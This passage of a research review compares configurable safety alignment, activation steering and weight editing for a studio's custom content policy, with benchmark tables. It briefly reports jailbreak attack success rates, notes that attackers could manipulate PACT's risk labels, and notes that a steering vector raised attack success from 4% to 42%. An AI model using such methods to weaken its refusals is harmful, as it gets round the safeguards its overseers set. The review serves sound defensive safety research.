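A model that follows every configuration it is given has no limits of its own. Si and colleagues addressed this in February 2026 with PACT, a version of Qwen3 8B that follows two policies. The global policy is trained into the weights and covers risks such as child exploitation, terrorism and practical help with violence. The operator's policy is written in the prompt and applies only if a request doesn't trigger the global one.

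PACT writes a short chain of reasoning before it replies. It checks the request against the global policy, then the operator's, and assigns a risk label. Each label leads to one of three actions: comply, guide the user towards something safer, or refuse. The global policy never permits "comply". The studio could define fights and severed limbs as separate labels, with "comply" for the first and "guide" for the second.

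The team trained the model on about 573,000 examples and compared it with other chat models, but not with CoSAlign or any steering method. These are the CoSA-Scores on CoSApien:

| Model | Allowed requests | Harmless requests | Disallowed requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.959 | 0.931 | 0.150 | 0.680 |
| TinyR1-Safety 8B, constructive mode | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.281 | 0.685 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.000 | 0.648 |

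The average scores are a poor measure of control. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best on the requests it was supposed to answer but came last of the three because flat refusals receive no credit. TinyR1-Safety came first because it offered more help in response to disallowed requests. These scores are not comparable with CoSAlign's 0.597, since Si and colleagues used automatic judges and dropped the 21 mixed requests.

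The PACT paper's own test, which is more revealing, has 5,361 requests in five risk categories absent from PACT's training, each randomly set to "comply" or "guide". PACT scored 0.885 on the "comply" requests, and the next best model scored 0.541. Without the written classification step, PACT's overall score fell from 0.557 to 0.234. Much of the control therefore comes from naming the risk before acting. The same in-house model wrote the test requests and many of the training requests, which probably made the test easier for PACT.

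The global policy does not guarantee safe answers. PACT safely answered 83.3% of the few CoSApien requests that triggered the policy. Si and colleagues also warn that a wrong label leads to a wrong action and that attackers could try to manipulate the labels.

### Judges that read the policy

A judge model can check finished dialogue against a written policy without being retrained each time the policy changes. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a policy before deciding whether content breaks it. This training raised its F1 score on CoSApien, which tests custom policies, from 0.822 to 0.882, while training on labels alone gave 0.818. Cutting the reasoning to one sentence made no difference on standard safety tests but lowered the CoSApien score to 0.837, so custom policies seem to need longer reasoning.

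Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, supply the clearest evidence about category control. Their judge, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, gives each reply a graded safety score under a written configuration. They tested it on replies that violated a single BeaverTails category and changed the rule for that category in two ways:

| Change to the configuration | Fall in "unsafe" verdicts, target category | Shift in other categories | Category precision |
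|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | 12.5 points | 2 points | 0.86 |
| Replace it with explicit permission | 70.8 points | 4 points | 0.95 |

Under the strict policy, the judge marked 84.3% of the target replies unsafe. Deleting the rule only lowered that figure to about 72%, apparently because the judge still applied ordinary ideas of safety. An operator should therefore state what is allowed instead of just leaving out the ban. The category precision of 0.95 is high, but it measures a judge's verdicts, not what a chat model writes.

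Jiang and colleagues also trained the judge on rules within a category. They had a language model list kinds of violation, sort them by severity and write stricter and looser versions of the rule. For violence, a loose version might ban only severed limbs and a strict one might ban blood as well. Anything that breaks the loose rule should break the strict one too. The team kept a pair of rules only if a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that this held for more than 95% of the relevant replies. Many of the rewritten rules failed the test because the language model didn't always follow its instructions about what to include and exclude.

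The judge then had to pick the version of the rule under which a reply was safer. It was right 78.2% of the time on pairs based on BeaverTails and 64.8% on pairs based on WildGuard's data. Random guessing would score 50%, and the best untrained judge scored 65.1% and 59.8%. Judges are far better at handling whole categories than distinctions within them. The team built the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, so accuracy on a studio's own rules could be lower.

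### Training one policy into the weights

CoSAlign and PACT need the policy in the prompt, whereas *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single written policy into the target model. A strong language model writes requests that would violate the policy, and the team keeps those for which adding the policy changes the target model's reply most. The target model with the policy in its prompt then acts as a teacher for a copy that doesn't see the policy. The copy writes a reply, and training moves its prediction for each word towards the teacher's.

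The table compares this with just putting the policy in the prompt. Each cell gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, then the share of harmless XSTest questions answered.

| Model | No added policy | Policy in the prompt | Policy trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% / 92.0% | 22.7% / 68.8% | 11.2% / 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.3% / 94.4% | 33.3% / 85.2% | 12.4% / 88.8% |
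| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.8% / 96.4% | 12.6% / 82.4% | 4.8% / 90.4% |

Training the policy into the model gave more protection with fewer false refusals, and average scores on three capability tests rose slightly. The comparison also included four other training methods, but no steering. The studio would, however, need another training run for every new policy. The method is also designed to make a model safer, and the published tests don't cover policies that permit content the model would otherwise refuse.

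Heyman and Vandeputte's gated steering similarly reproduces the effect of a prompt, but with a small addition to the activations instead of new weights. The studio could in principle train one such addition for each policy and switch between them.

### Whether steering beats prompting

No published test appears to compare a configuration-trained model with steering or weight arithmetic on the same benchmark. Jiang and colleagues write that steering "lacks the fine-grained adaptability" needed for complex safety rules, but their main experiments don't test this claim. Prompting is the closest to a common baseline, because researchers have compared it with both approaches.

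The best-known comparison with steering is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues. They tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters bring 500 different concepts into their replies, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

Score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

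Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent reply that mentions bridges often still scores 0 if it ignores the question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting did far better than the other methods, especially on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored between 0.40 and 0.63. But difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.929 for a prompted language model. This suggests that the studio could use activations to recognise a violent scene even if it relies on a prompt to control the reply.

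Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the sites, features chosen this way scored about as well as the low-rank adapter had on the original concepts. However, the new labels may simply have been easier, since prompting also worked better with them, and prompting still scored higher than the features. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

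The result also depends on what the operator wants to change. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits scored 90.8, and prompting it scored 87.9. Steering scored only 51.4 at imitating public figures, while prompting scored 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it doesn't supply facts about Marie Curie or a pirate's vocabulary. The studio should therefore describe its gangster in the prompt, even if it adjusts refusals with a vector.

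*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared steering with prompting on personality, sentiment and language features, using targets at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, steering could match or beat prompting. Prompting scored about the same at all three levels, but steering fell well behind it at the two finer levels, and furthest behind at the finest. The experiment didn't cover safety rules, but it suggests that steering will work better for a broad rule such as "less violence" than for a specific one such as "violence without severed limbs".

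### What prompting can and can't connect

CoSAlign beats prompting and prompting usually beats steering, but these results don't show that CoSAlign beats steering, because the two comparisons use different kinds of prompts. *AxBench* uses prompts for things the model doesn't refuse to do. Zhang and colleagues prompt a model to set aside restrictions from its own training, which Llama 3.1 8B often failed to do, so prompting is a weaker competitor in their tests. A steering vector acts directly on the tendency to refuse, so it might produce more of the violent scenes the studio wants than a prompt does. It might also produce more of the hateful ones, and neither benchmark measures that.

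Steering compares more favorably with prompting when the aim is to make a model refuse more. Lowet and Kurzeja found that a refusal vector protected a model better than system prompts did, both in long contexts and when an attacker refined a message over many attempts. CoSAlign also puts its configuration in the system prompt, so its control might weaken over a long conversation too. Zhang and colleagues tested this control on single requests, so their results can't show whether it does.

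The studies also use different models and scales. *AxBench* and the CoSA-Score both combine helpfulness with control, but the same score means something different on each.

### The three approaches side by side

In the table, † marks a result obtained with a different model or metric from the others in its row. These results show what researchers have measured for each approach, but readers can't use them to rank the approaches.

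| | Trained to follow configurations | Activation steering | Weight arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category precision | 0.95 for Jiang and colleagues' judge; not measured for a chat model † | SafeSteer's tests don't allow a calculation | RESTA changes all categories together |
| Fineness of the rule | Can state "violence but no severed limbs"; 8% disallowed answers across CoSApien's five policies † | Mostly whole categories; falls behind prompting on finer targets † | Safety in general |
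| Capability cost | 0.9 points on average for CoSAlign on Llama 3.1 8B † | About 1 point for reasoning but 13 for social behaviours when reducing refusal in *SteeringSafety* † | About 0.5% to 2.4% on newly learned tasks for RESTA on Llama 2 † |
| Robustness | PACT replied safely to 87.6% of WildJailbreak requests, with only its global policy active † | A self-awareness vector raised attack success on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%, as Li and colleagues found † | Rank-One Safety Injection cut attack success on Qwen2.5 7B from 90.7% to 36.7% † |
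| Access needed | The system prompt, once someone has trained the model | Internal activations during every reply | Weight files, and often a related fine-tuned model |
| Cost of a new policy | Writing and reviewing text | Collecting examples and tuning layer and strength | Usually another fine-tuned copy, then tuning the strength |

In the last row, configurations have the advantage only after someone has paid for the training. A studio with one stable policy might never recover the cost of 122,000 preference pairs. Steering costs less to set up. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of ways to adapt models, concludes that refusal vectors built from very few examples can work across many prompts and languages. Conditional Activation Steering also lets an operator reuse one refusal vector with new conditions, so a new category needs only a new detector.

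The robustness row is the hardest to interpret because each result measures something different. PACT's result shows how well its fixed policy withstands disguised requests. The steering result shows that a vector built for another purpose can weaken refusals, and the weight-editing result shows how much protection an edit designed for safety can add.

A fair comparison would apply the game developer's policy to one chat model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, in four ways: in the prompt, through CoSAlign, through conditional steering and through a weight edit. CoSApien's 40 prompts for that policy are too few, since one changed answer moves a rate by 2.5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B write 2,000 more prompts for each policy, and the same method could supply a larger test. Each prompt would need a label for the specific rule it tests, so that evaluators could check whether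 the model wrote the sword fight without describing severed limbs.
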